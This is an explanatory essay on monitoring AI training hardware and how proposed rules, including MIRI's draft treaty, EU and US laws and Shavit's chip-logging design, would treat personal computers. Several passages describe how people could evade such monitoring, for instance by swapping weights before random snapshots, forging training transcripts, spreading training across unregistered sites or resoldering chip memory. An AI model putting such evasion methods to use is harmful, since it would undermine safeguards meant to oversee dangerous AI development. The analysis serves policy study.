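# Personal computers and the monitoring of AI training: protecting private ownership and use of hardware

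## Compute monitoring and the place of personal computers

Compute monitoring means collecting information on who holds AI-capable hardware and what they do with it, in order to enforce rules on the training of AI models. It consists mostly of proposals from researchers who think some training could be dangerous enough that governments will want reports on it, or a way to stop it. The proposals focus on large datacenters, but closely related chips are also used in gaming PCs, home workstations and hobbyists' server racks. These machines are personal compute, meaning hardware that an individual owns or controls for private use. Anyone designing a monitoring regime has to decide how to treat them, even if the decision is to exempt them.

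### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that determine how an input becomes an output. Training sets those numbers by running examples through the network, measuring the error in the output, adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeating this thousands or millions of times. Fine-tuning is the same process applied to an already trained model, usually with much less data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, which does not change the parameters.

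Rules on AI training apply to computation that changes a model's parameters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes fine-tuning but excludes prompting a model or serving a finished chatbot, even to millions of people. A student who uses a gaming PC to fine-tune an open model on her lecture notes has therefore carried out a training run, which differs only in size from the runs that cause concern.

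The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a datacenter chip that is the field's standard reference, performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take ten H100s about a year at full speed. One H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, a figure in European law, and about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, the figure in American state laws. Training rarely reaches much more than half of a chip's rated speed, so the actual times would be longer.

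### Datacenter chips and gaming cards

A datacenter accelerator differs from a consumer GPU, the graphics card in a gaming PC, mainly in how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Shavit compares the H100, at 900 gigabytes per second, with the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming card, at 64. Newer products have succeeded both chips, but the comparison shows the scale of the difference. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips, which must repeatedly exchange large tables of numbers during training. With links a fourteenth as fast, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

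Inference needs far less traffic between chips than training does. A gaming card that works poorly as one of many chips training a very large model can therefore be quite good at running one. Datacenter chips also tend to use less energy for the same work, and licence terms often keep consumer cards out of datacenters.

A gaming card does the same arithmetic as an AI chip, so the two differ only in degree. Scher and colleagues concede that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips, and their definition includes hardware that wasn't designed for AI but could be repurposed for it. Their treaty exempts the owner of a gaming PC only because the quantity of hardware is below a numerical threshold.

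### Why regulators look at hardware

Chips are easier to monitor than data, code or finished models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy without leaving a trace. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and they often have serial numbers burned into the silicon. Running them in bulk takes a lot of power and cooling, and very few firms can make them. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide, as of 2023, that could make chips with features small enough for efficient training. An authority that monitored those plants could trace each chip to its buyer, usually a datacenter operator with staff to handle the paperwork.

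Shavit models compute monitoring on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, depending on how long they run and how they are arranged, so the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check how they are being used. Harmful and harmless training likewise use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so a government that knows a datacenter exists still knows little about what goes on inside it.

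Hardware becomes less useful as a target for regulation as holdings get smaller. Scher and colleagues think a datacenter with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A home PC is far below that level. Monitoring also has to separate training from other work. Even datacenter chips run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether it was training a neural network. A home computer runs games, edits video and holds its owner's letters and tax returns, so a monitor looking for training there has to distinguish it from everything else on the machine.

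### What the law asks of developers

The rules in force in December 2026 mostly impose no obligations on people who merely own chips. In the European Union, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. That threshold remains in the European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, though the Commission can change it as the technology develops.

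The duties fall on the "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Someone who fine-tunes another firm's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. For a model at the threshold, one H100 would need more than a century to do that much computation. The Commission's guidance does not bind the courts, but nothing in it comes close to covering a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model at home and keeps the result.

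California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, works in a similar way. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general model with more than 10^26 operations. Such developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. When the statute measures a model, it counts the computing power used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning. But the definition of a developer depends on the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, so on the natural reading it excludes someone who fine-tunes a giant open model at home.

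New York and Illinois have followed. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and, according to KPMG, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the act exempts academic research at accredited universities, and JD Supra's legal commentary *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that it does not regulate ordinary users as a separate class. Illinois's law, enacted in mid-2026, also requires yearly independent audits of large developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

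Earlier American measures came closer to regulating hardware. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, California's Senate Bill 1047 would have placed duties on firms that rent out computing power as well as on developers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for reports from developers of the largest models and from holders of very large computing clusters, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The White House's June 2026 order sets up only a voluntary arrangement for showing models to the government before release. Export controls do apply to chips, but they govern who may buy them abroad, so they seldom concern an American with a graphics card at home.

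All the reporting laws rely on what developers disclose about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the Californian approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. If a developer doesn't disclose a training run, those bodies have no claim to check. Compute monitoring would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty, in the form of a list of who has the chips and some record of what the chips did. Senate Bill 53 takes a small step in this direction by requiring California's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, whether outsiders could verify who is covered. But monitoring the chips would also affect everyone who owns them, most of whom will never train a large model.

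### Keeping a computer, using it and being left alone with it

An owner has three separate interests in keeping the hardware, using it freely within the general law, and doing so unobserved. A rule can respect one of these interests and still violate another.

The MIRI draft would leave legal title to chips in private hands, but chips in smaller clusters above its size limit might have to move into a larger monitored datacenter, where their owners would use them over a network. Scher and colleagues do not find this overly onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. The comparison is a little hasty, because cloud customers never had the machines at home. Someone who bought chips specifically to keep data off other people's premises would still legally own them but lose the benefit they were bought for.

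In Shavit's scheme for datacenter chips, the chip's firmware keeps a record for later inspection. The owner keeps the chip and can run anything the rules allow, but gives up some privacy, though the inspector is meant to see a cryptographic fingerprint of the model and never the model itself.

Firmware can also restrict how owners use their hardware without monitoring them. Nvidia once sold gaming cards with a built-in limit on cryptocurrency mining, which Shavit cites as a precedent. Buyers kept their cards and nobody read their files, but the limit made a lawful use less worthwhile.

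Compulsory purchase, by contrast, would take an owner's graphics card without revealing what it had run. Scher and colleagues mention the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, under which the government may take private property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation. Money can make up for the loss of a card, but not obviously for the disclosure of a log of someone's activity. Legal protection is also uneven, since a right-to-compute law that protects owning and using hardware, as Montana's 2025 law does, might still allow a rule that only requires owners to report.

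### The case for an exemption, and the gap it could leave

Even advocates of monitoring think it should not extend to people's own computers. Shavit considered using hardware to enforce rules against the misuse of finished models, but this would require policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers, which Shavit called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The proposal focuses instead on the making of the most dangerous models. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI much more than Shavit would, but they too doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

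Both works state the principle in about a sentence and assume the reader will accept it. It is also convenient, because small machines are numerous, hard to find and currently unable to do the training of most concern. Shavit adds that a monitoring system that cannot reach small-scale training gives an authoritarian government less to abuse. Unlike the argument from convenience, this reason would still hold if home computers became far more capable.

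One worry about leaving some hardware unmonitored is that people will move their training to it. Shavit accepts that inspectors cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to fit on unmonitored chips, and that people can do serious harm with such runs, for instance by training a vision model for a terrorist's drone. Large-scale training might also move to consumer cards. Work from 2022 and 2023 suggested that this was possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. In that event Shavit would consider searching for undeclared datacenters, regulating the fast network switches that join many chips together, or retrofitting consumer chips so that inspectors could monitor them too. Retrofitting conflicts with the ethical objection unless it is limited to warehouses full of gaming cards, and Shavit does not say where the limit would be.

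Scher and colleagues note that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen about threefold each year. Over five years that compounds to a factor of 243, so a job that needed a thousand chips would need about four. If the trend continues, they expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and monitoring datacenters would no longer be enough.

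How dangerous it is for a home computer to catch up with an old frontier depends on whether the risk comes from a fixed level of capability or from being ahead of everyone else. Shavit leans towards the second view, suggesting that the most worrying training runs may be those at the frontier, which produce abilities society has had no time to adapt to. On this view, a home computer that reaches an old frontier is not an emergency, and the runs that matter most will probably still need many chips. Scher and colleagues think that some abilities, such as help with biological weapons, may stay dangerous no matter how long the world has had to prepare. California's legislature left the question open, stating in its findings for Senate Bill 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

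The MIRI draft tries to avoid the need to monitor consumer computers, such as gaming PCs, by restricting research into more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. Under the plan, a researcher who looks for a way to train large models with less computing power may be breaking the law.

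## How rules separate personal hardware from monitored hardware

A government that promises to leave home computers alone needs a test that a buyer, a shop or an inspector can apply to a particular machine. The test could be based on the type of chip, the size of a training run, the combined speed of connected chips, or the memory on them. The same hardware can pass one of these tests and fail another.

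### Chip types and performance scores

The simplest rule would name the products it covers, including datacenter accelerators and excluding gaming cards. Buyers could tell from the packaging whether a product was covered, but manufacturers decide how their products are labeled. Nvidia sells desktop machines for developing AI at home or in a small office. A rule based on marketing would cover a hobbyist who bought one of these machines but exempt a warehouse of gaming cards with a hundred times the computing power.

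Scher and colleagues therefore put little weight on the label. They leave the exact definition of an AI chip to a future annex, and the rest of their treaty measures how much work the chips can do. One of its measures is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles this figure because each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so its TPP stays the same. The formula ignores speedups from sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros, though manufacturers often include them in advertised speeds.

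American export rules have already used this score to control a gaming card. In October 2023 the Commerce Department issued rules requiring a licence to export chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. Chips not designed or marketed for datacenters were exempt only if they scored below that. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so it needed a licence even though Nvidia sold it for games. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, for Chinese buyers. Americans could still buy the original card at home, but the case showed that a rule based on performance can cover a consumer product even if the rule doesn't mention consumers.

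### The size of a training run

MIRI's draft treaty sets its main limits on the training run. A run of up to 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to report the run before starting it and let the treaty's technical body monitor it. The draft prohibits larger runs. For post-training, which includes fine-tuning, the prohibition starts at 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts any training of a model made before the treaty as post-training, so the lower limit would apply to anyone who fine-tunes one of today's open models.

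This test exempts anyone who owns a lot of hardware and trains nothing on it, such as an animation studio. It applies to everyone else, however little hardware they have. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a report on a monitored run must include the code, the data and the estimated FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must also approve the run, and the technical body can pause it. The draft restricts what staff may do with personal and medical information in the training data, but they would still have access to it. For a private person, this is much more intrusive than declaring a graphics card.

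Whether a private person would ever get that far is a matter of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers, at which each chip is rated at 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and running at half their rated speed:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times larger and would take two years. Using 8-bit numbers does not lower the count, because the draft counts operations either in full or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

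MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The RTX 4090, with a third of the H100's TPP, is at the top of that range. The same sum for smaller machines, again at half speed, gives these times:

| Hardware | Reporting required (10^22) | Post-training prohibited (10^23) | All training prohibited (10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
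| 1 H100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| Gaming card at a third of an H100 | 1 year | 10 years | 96 years |
| Consumer machine at a tenth of an H100 | 3.2 years | 32 years | 320 years |

These times rest on assumptions that favor small machines, which also have much less memory and cannot hold a large model while training it. Someone with a single gaming card would need to run it continuously for a year before having to file a report. With four cards it would take about three months, which a determined hobbyist might do on purpose but is unlikely to do by accident.

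*Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) describes training a small language model from scratch on two of Nvidia's compact desktop AI computers, wired together. The model had 896.5 million parameters and trained on 5.22 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in four days. Training compute is usually estimated as six times the parameters times the tokens, which here comes to 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP. At that pace, the pair would need almost four years to reach the reporting threshold.

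Scher and colleagues defend sixteen H100s as a safe amount to leave unmonitored because a prohibited run on them would take two years, which is impractically long. But the table shows that the same sixteen chips could pass the draft's limit on post-training in 73 days. Private owners at the top of the exempt range could therefore easily break the rule on fine-tuning without being monitored.

A run threshold can also depend on the training data. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that President Biden's rescinded order asked for reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A biology department with sixteen H100s could have reached the lower figure in those same ten weeks. To apply such a rule, the authorities must know what data the machine used as well as how long it ran.

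An authority can learn how many FLOP a training run used only if the owner reports it or the authority examines what the machine does, and most owners of private machines would object to being examined this way. The authority can enforce a limit on hardware just by counting the chips.

### The capacity of a cluster

The draft calls a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents a covered chip cluster. This threshold equals 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, or a TPP of 253,440. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives the rated power of an eight-chip H100 server as 10.2 kilowatts, so two of them would draw as much power as ten large electric heaters. By MIRI's ratio, matching 16 H100s would take between 48 and 160 consumer PCs. Scher and colleagues say that a few old games consoles would not reach the threshold.

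Governments would have 120 days to bring all clusters over the limit into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Owners of these clusters would need to get approval and give two weeks' notice before transferring a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, and the owner would need permission to sell it for parts.

The figure of sixteen follows from the limit on training runs, so how much hardware a person may keep at home depends mostly on how small a training run the regulator considers dangerous. If sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, 160 would reach 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in the same time, and 1,600 would reach California's threshold of 10^26. A regulator worried only about runs of California's size could leave private clusters a hundred times larger unmonitored.

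MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much computation would produce dangerous capabilities, and argues for a low limit for that reason. The 10^24 FLOP limit is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The post also says that clusters as small as sixteen H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

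Biden's order set a much higher threshold for hardware. It called for reports on computing clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in a single datacenter, joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second. (Rahman gives the link speed as 300, the figure in the Commerce Department's later proposal for carrying out the order.) Reaching that capacity would take about 101,000 H100s, some 6,300 times the MIRI limit, or about 300,000 top gaming cards in one datacenter. The order did not need to define a personal computer, because no personal computer comes close to that capacity. It also called only for reports and did not require owners to move their chips.

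Which chips are counted together matters much more when the limit is as low as MIRI's. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners have networked them to work on something together.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the choice of 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the links used in AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter. This threshold works for separating one house from another but no longer works inside a house, because the two desktops in the DGX Spark experiment had a direct link of 200 gigabits per second. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* adds that nobody can enforce a limit on network speed when a chip is sold. These limitations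 hardly matter for most private owners, since a fast link only means that the authorities count the machines together, and two or three desktops still have far less computing power than sixteen H100s.

The other two conditions could cover people by accident. Fifty gaming PCs with top graphics cards, at a third of an H100 each, come to 16.7 H100-equivalents. On a literal reading, an internet café with that many machines has a covered cluster, even if its customers only play games. The definition doesn't mention ownership either, so fifty students with good gaming PCs in one residence might count too. Volunteers who each lend a home computer to a shared scientific project have also networked their machines to work together, however slow their connections are.

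The drafters plainly don't want any of this, since they say the limit should be high enough that ordinary people don't break the rules. A requirement that the chips be under common control would exclude the student residence, and an exception for machines in ordinary consumer use would exclude the café, but the draft contains neither.

The limit could also change. Scher and colleagues say it might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, about 24 top gaming cards. Their draft would let the head of the technical body make an urgent change that took effect immediately and lasted up to thirty days without approval from the United States and China. Someone who bought hardware because it was exempt could find it covered a week later.

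### Memory as a second limit

In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on memory. Under the revised definition, a cluster is covered if it exceeds either the computing capacity of sixteen H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes.

The change addresses a weakness in counting only speed. Nvidia's older A100 chip has a little under a third of the H100's speed, but one version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Fifty of that version total 15.8 H100-equivalents, just under the original limit, but hold 4,000 gigabytes. Someone secretly training a large model could use them to fit much more of it into each unregistered site and lose less time sending pieces of it over the internet.

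Rahman calculates that the memory limit would cut the largest model such a site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. MIRI's April post says this would nearly double the cost of evasion. Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a model of 10^25 FLOP.

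Rahman argues that hardly anyone else would be affected by the limit. Workstations with four to eight GPUs would stay well below it, as would a standard eight-chip server with 640 gigabytes. Rendering farms would also stay below it because their cards use a different kind of memory. Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, but this doesn't fit the proposal's limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which seventeen 80-gigabyte chips would exceed with a total of 1,360.

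Whether gaming cards count depends on which type of memory the rule names. MIRI's explanation uses the term "high-bandwidth memory", the stacked memory that manufacturers build into datacenter chips, whereas gaming cards use a cheaper type called GDDR. The revised definition uses "accelerator memory", which could mean any memory an AI chip works from. Some desktop computers have a single pool of ordinary memory that the processor and graphics chip share. This pool can be very large, and Apple has sold its Mac Studio desktop with as much as 512 gigabytes.

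The table below applies both limits to a range of machines. In it, a top gaming card counts as a third of an H100 and is assumed to have 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Over the capacity limit? | Over the memory limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC, one card | 0.3 | 32 | No | No |
| Hobby rig, eight gaming cards | 2.7 | 256 | No | No |
| Two DGX Spark desktops | Under 1 | 256 | No | No |
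| Three desktops with 512 GB each | Well under 16 | 1,536 | No | Only if shared memory counts |
| Café with 50 gaming PCs | 16.7 | 1,600 | Yes | Only if GDDR counts |
| University lab, 17 A100s | 5.4 | 1,360 | No | Yes |
| University lab, one server with eight newer chips | 18 | 1,536 | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary gamers and almost all hobbyists are safe under either reading. But if shared memory counts, three very large desktops would be a covered cluster, and their owner might have to give up keeping them at home. Such machines can run big models slowly, but they are poor at training, which is what the treaty is about. Writing "high-bandwidth memory" into the definition itself would avoid the problem but leave large stocks of consumer memory uncounted.

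The limits burden university labs most. MIRI's *Summary* describes sixteen H100s as about the size of the cluster at a well-funded lab, so the original limit already fell in the middle of the range of academic clusters. The memory limit extends registration to poorer departments. At Rahman's price of $7,000 each, seventeen A100s cost $119,000, against $400,000 for sixteen H100s at the prices in the same paper. A department that bought older chips to save money would have to register at about a third of the computing power that the original rule allowed.

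The last row of the table shows how quickly equipment can outgrow a fixed limit that was meant to exempt it. Rahman's own hardware list puts each chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, with 192 gigabytes of memory. A single server with eight of these chips would exceed both limits. The assurance about workstations with four to eight GPUs therefore holds for 80-gigabyte chips, but not for the next generation at the upper end of that range.

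A card's memory can also be changed. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* considers evaders who remove high-capacity memory from other devices and solder it onto a chip board. A record of the memory a card had when it was sold would therefore not establish what memory it has now.

### The dispute over eight GPUs

Public argument has centred on a lower and simpler limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that it would be illegal to have "nine GPUs that powerful in your garage" without international monitoring. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accurately described this as a ban on possessing more than eight state-of-the-art GPUs without oversight.

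In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review, Collier pointed out that frontier training runs used tens of thousands of GPUs. She wrote that more mainstream AI safety organisations think the proposal is impossible to carry out and would ruin the world economy if anyone did. She also argued that the limit cannot be separated from the theory behind it. As she reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a single superintelligent AI to be able to improve its own code until it hardly matters how much hardware it has. If they are right, nine chips in a garage could endanger everyone. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with many chances to notice trouble, has much less reason to worry about those chips. The economic objection seems weaker to the extent that the limit requires monitoring and allows existing uses of the chips to continue. The enforcement objection is harder to answer, given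 what MIRI concedes about clusters twice that size.

A second argument broke out on the forum LessWrong, under Rob Bensinger's *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*, which defended the book against the philosopher Will MacAskill. Oliver Habryka, a commenter, suggested that MacAskill really objected to crude tools such as "banning anyone from having more than 8 GPUs". Someone replied that this was a straw man, since the book had proposed eight top chips as a possible point at which monitoring begins, and that the bare phrase "8 GPUs" makes people think of consumer hardware. MacAskill later wrote that he didn't oppose compute monitoring at all.

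The reply is right about the hardware, since eight H100s are equivalent to about 24 top gaming cards, which few people own. *Article II* of the draft treaty on the book's website avoids the confusion by counting in H100-equivalents. The reply is less convincing about the word "ban". Under the book's proposal, it would be illegal to keep nine H100s unmonitored. MIRI's later draft sets the limit twice as high, but the owner of a covered cluster would probably have to move it out of the garage.

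The book's online material says H100s are typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than consumer CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Another commenter objected to this comparison, saying that people would first run into the prohibition with consumer GPUs. One participant put both the H100 and the RTX 5080, a gaming card, at around 50 trillion FLOP/s and said the real difference was memory, 80 gigabytes against 16. The same person then conceded that the H100 is much faster at the low-precision arithmetic AI uses, which is the kind that raises a chip's TPP.

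Someone who had helped write the online material accepted much of the criticism. This person wrote that the gap between an H100 and a top consumer GPU is probably less than tenfold, and that the desktop GPUs Nvidia markets for AI are often within a factor of three of datacenter chips. The writer expected those desktop GPUs to count as AI chips under the treaty "and thus become controlled". The writer also thought that having to ban the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but that banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. The writer held these views weakly and wanted to leave the definition to the treaty's technical body.

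That is one contributor's opinion in a comment thread, but it would protect less hardware than phrases like "hobbyists and consumers" suggest. A family laptop would surely be protected, but the best graphics card on sale might not be. If a desktop GPU were classified as an AI chip under MIRI's draft, it could be sold only if the technical body authorised and tracked the sale. The classification would not make a single machine a covered cluster.

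## Inspections and logs kept on the chip

Shavit's 2023 design is the fullest plan for checking how chips have been used while trying to spare personal devices. It applies only to datacenter chips and aims to let their owners prove they have followed the rules without revealing their models, data or methods. Shavit presents it as a high-level design with several unsolved problems, some of which matter a good deal to small users.

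### Snapshots at random times

The monitoring begins in the chip's firmware, which has a tiny chance at every clock cycle of briefly freezing the chip and copying the model weights in its memory. In Shavit's worked example, this happens about once every ten days on each chip. The timing has to be random, because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in a harmless set of weights just before it.

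The copy of the weights goes into storage that the owner controls, and the chip keeps only a hash of it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash or find a different file with the same hash. An inspector who reads the hash learns nothing about the weights, but can later use it to check that the owner has presented the right copy.

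The firmware can store the hash on the chip, in memory that the owner cannot change, so that no data leaves the building before an inspection. Alternatively, the chip can send the hash to a server that the inspectors trust and wait for a reply before resuming. A computer without an internet connection would then stop at its first snapshot.

Owners would lose control of the firmware, because the chip would run only versions that the manufacturer had signed, and the manufacturer would sign only versions that kept the log. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs put in different parts of memory. The owner could save a copy of the compiled program with each snapshot, so that inspectors could work out the location afterwards. Shavit also considers a more invasive option, in which a server trusted by the inspectors approves each training program before the chip will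 run it, much as Apple approves iPhone apps. Needing this permission would burden owners much more than keeping a log.

### The training transcript

A snapshot is of little use on its own, because it contains only one chip's share of a large model's weights. The owner therefore also keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the settings, the random seed, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints of the whole model saved along the way. Training is nearly deterministic, so the same starting point, settings and data lead to almost the same weights. This lets the owner use the transcript to show how the weights in the snapshot were produced.

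The owner keeps the transcript and sends the authority only hashes of the settings, the checkpoints and the pieces of data. The authority may also need a few basic figures, such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints, but it doesn't see the text, the images or the code. Plain hashes still leak a little, because an official who already had a particular document could hash it and look for a match in the list. The owner can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each piece of data before hashing it.

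### The visit and the replay

The authority picks chips at random from a directory of owners. An inspector travels to the site, or the owner removes the storage drives and ships the server to a neutral place. The inspector checks the serial number to make sure the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip, then reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit wants a physical inspection because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic safeguards, but usually only by damaging it in ways that are hard to hide.

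An inspector visiting a datacenter sees racks of servers, but one visiting a home would intrude on the owner's private life, however well the hashes protected the files. Shipping the computer away for inspection would avoid the visit but leave the owner without it in the meantime. Owners could not safely refuse inspection, because Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

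To check the transcript, the owner loads it into a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes. It then starts from one checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint or the snapshot. The match need only be approximate, because tiny hardware differences make the results of identical runs diverge. Repeating a few stretches takes far less computing than repeating the whole run.

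The cluster can also check whether the run followed the rules, for instance by examining a sample of the data or testing the finished model on a benchmark. The inspectors learn only whether the owner passed or failed, and a failure leads to an investigation. Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of chip to avoid compatibility problems. That seems manageable for a few types of datacenter chip, but much less so for the range of graphics cards in private use.

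In 2023 nobody had a secure way to do this replay check. The check builds on proof-of-learning, a technique researchers had already fooled with fake transcripts. Shavit's version is harder to secure because a cheat has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. One remedy is to make owners commit to their settings and data before training begins. Shavit also points out that inspectors could keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Secret tests might deter a dishonest company, but an honest hobbyist who failed one would have trouble finding out why.

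### How many chips inspectors must visit

The inspectors don't need to see every chip. A large training run uses many chips, and finding one of them is enough. Shavit gives this formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each period.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
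- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the total number of chips.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days.

H ÷ (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time. Dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term with e is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the period. For a 30-day period with a snapshot every ten days on average, that chance is 95 percent. The ratio of logarithms gives the number of random picks needed to find one incriminating chip with probability p, and Tm ÷ T spreads those picks over the length of the run.

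Shavit's table assumes H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s, a 30-day run, a 30-day monitoring period and a 90 percent chance of detection. The figures below are for 10 million chips. The last row is an addition to the original table, calculated with the same formula and assumptions.

| Run to catch | FLOP | H100s needed for 30 days | Inspections a year | Inspections per chip a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected model with a trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10^26 | 49,000 | 6,020 | 0.0006 |
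| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,800 | 77,200 | 0.008 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 990 | 299,000 | 0.03 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 5.76 × 10^23 | 220 | 1.33 million | 0.13 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.14 × 10^23 | 120 | 2.43 million | 0.24 |
| Smallest run reportable under MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 | 4 | 76 million | 7.6 |

Inspectors would need to make 76 million visits a year, more than seven for every chip in the world, to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of 10^22 FLOP. A single H100 can finish a run of that size in about four months. If the threshold is below about 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would need to make more visits a year than there are chips.

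The formula slightly overstates the number of visits needed at this scale, because it assumes inspectors can pick the same chip twice. Even if they never repeated a chip within a month, they would have to visit nearly half of all chips every month. But a snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice H. To be sure of catching a run of 10^22 FLOP itself, the authority would have to halve H, which doubles the visits to about 153 million.

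The number of inspectors also limits what inspections can cover. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. At that rate, six inspectors could look for training runs of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, but it would take about 1,300 to look for runs the size of Chinchilla's and 76,000 to look for runs of 10^22 FLOP. An inspector driving from house to house would also struggle to check chips as quickly as one working in a datacenter.

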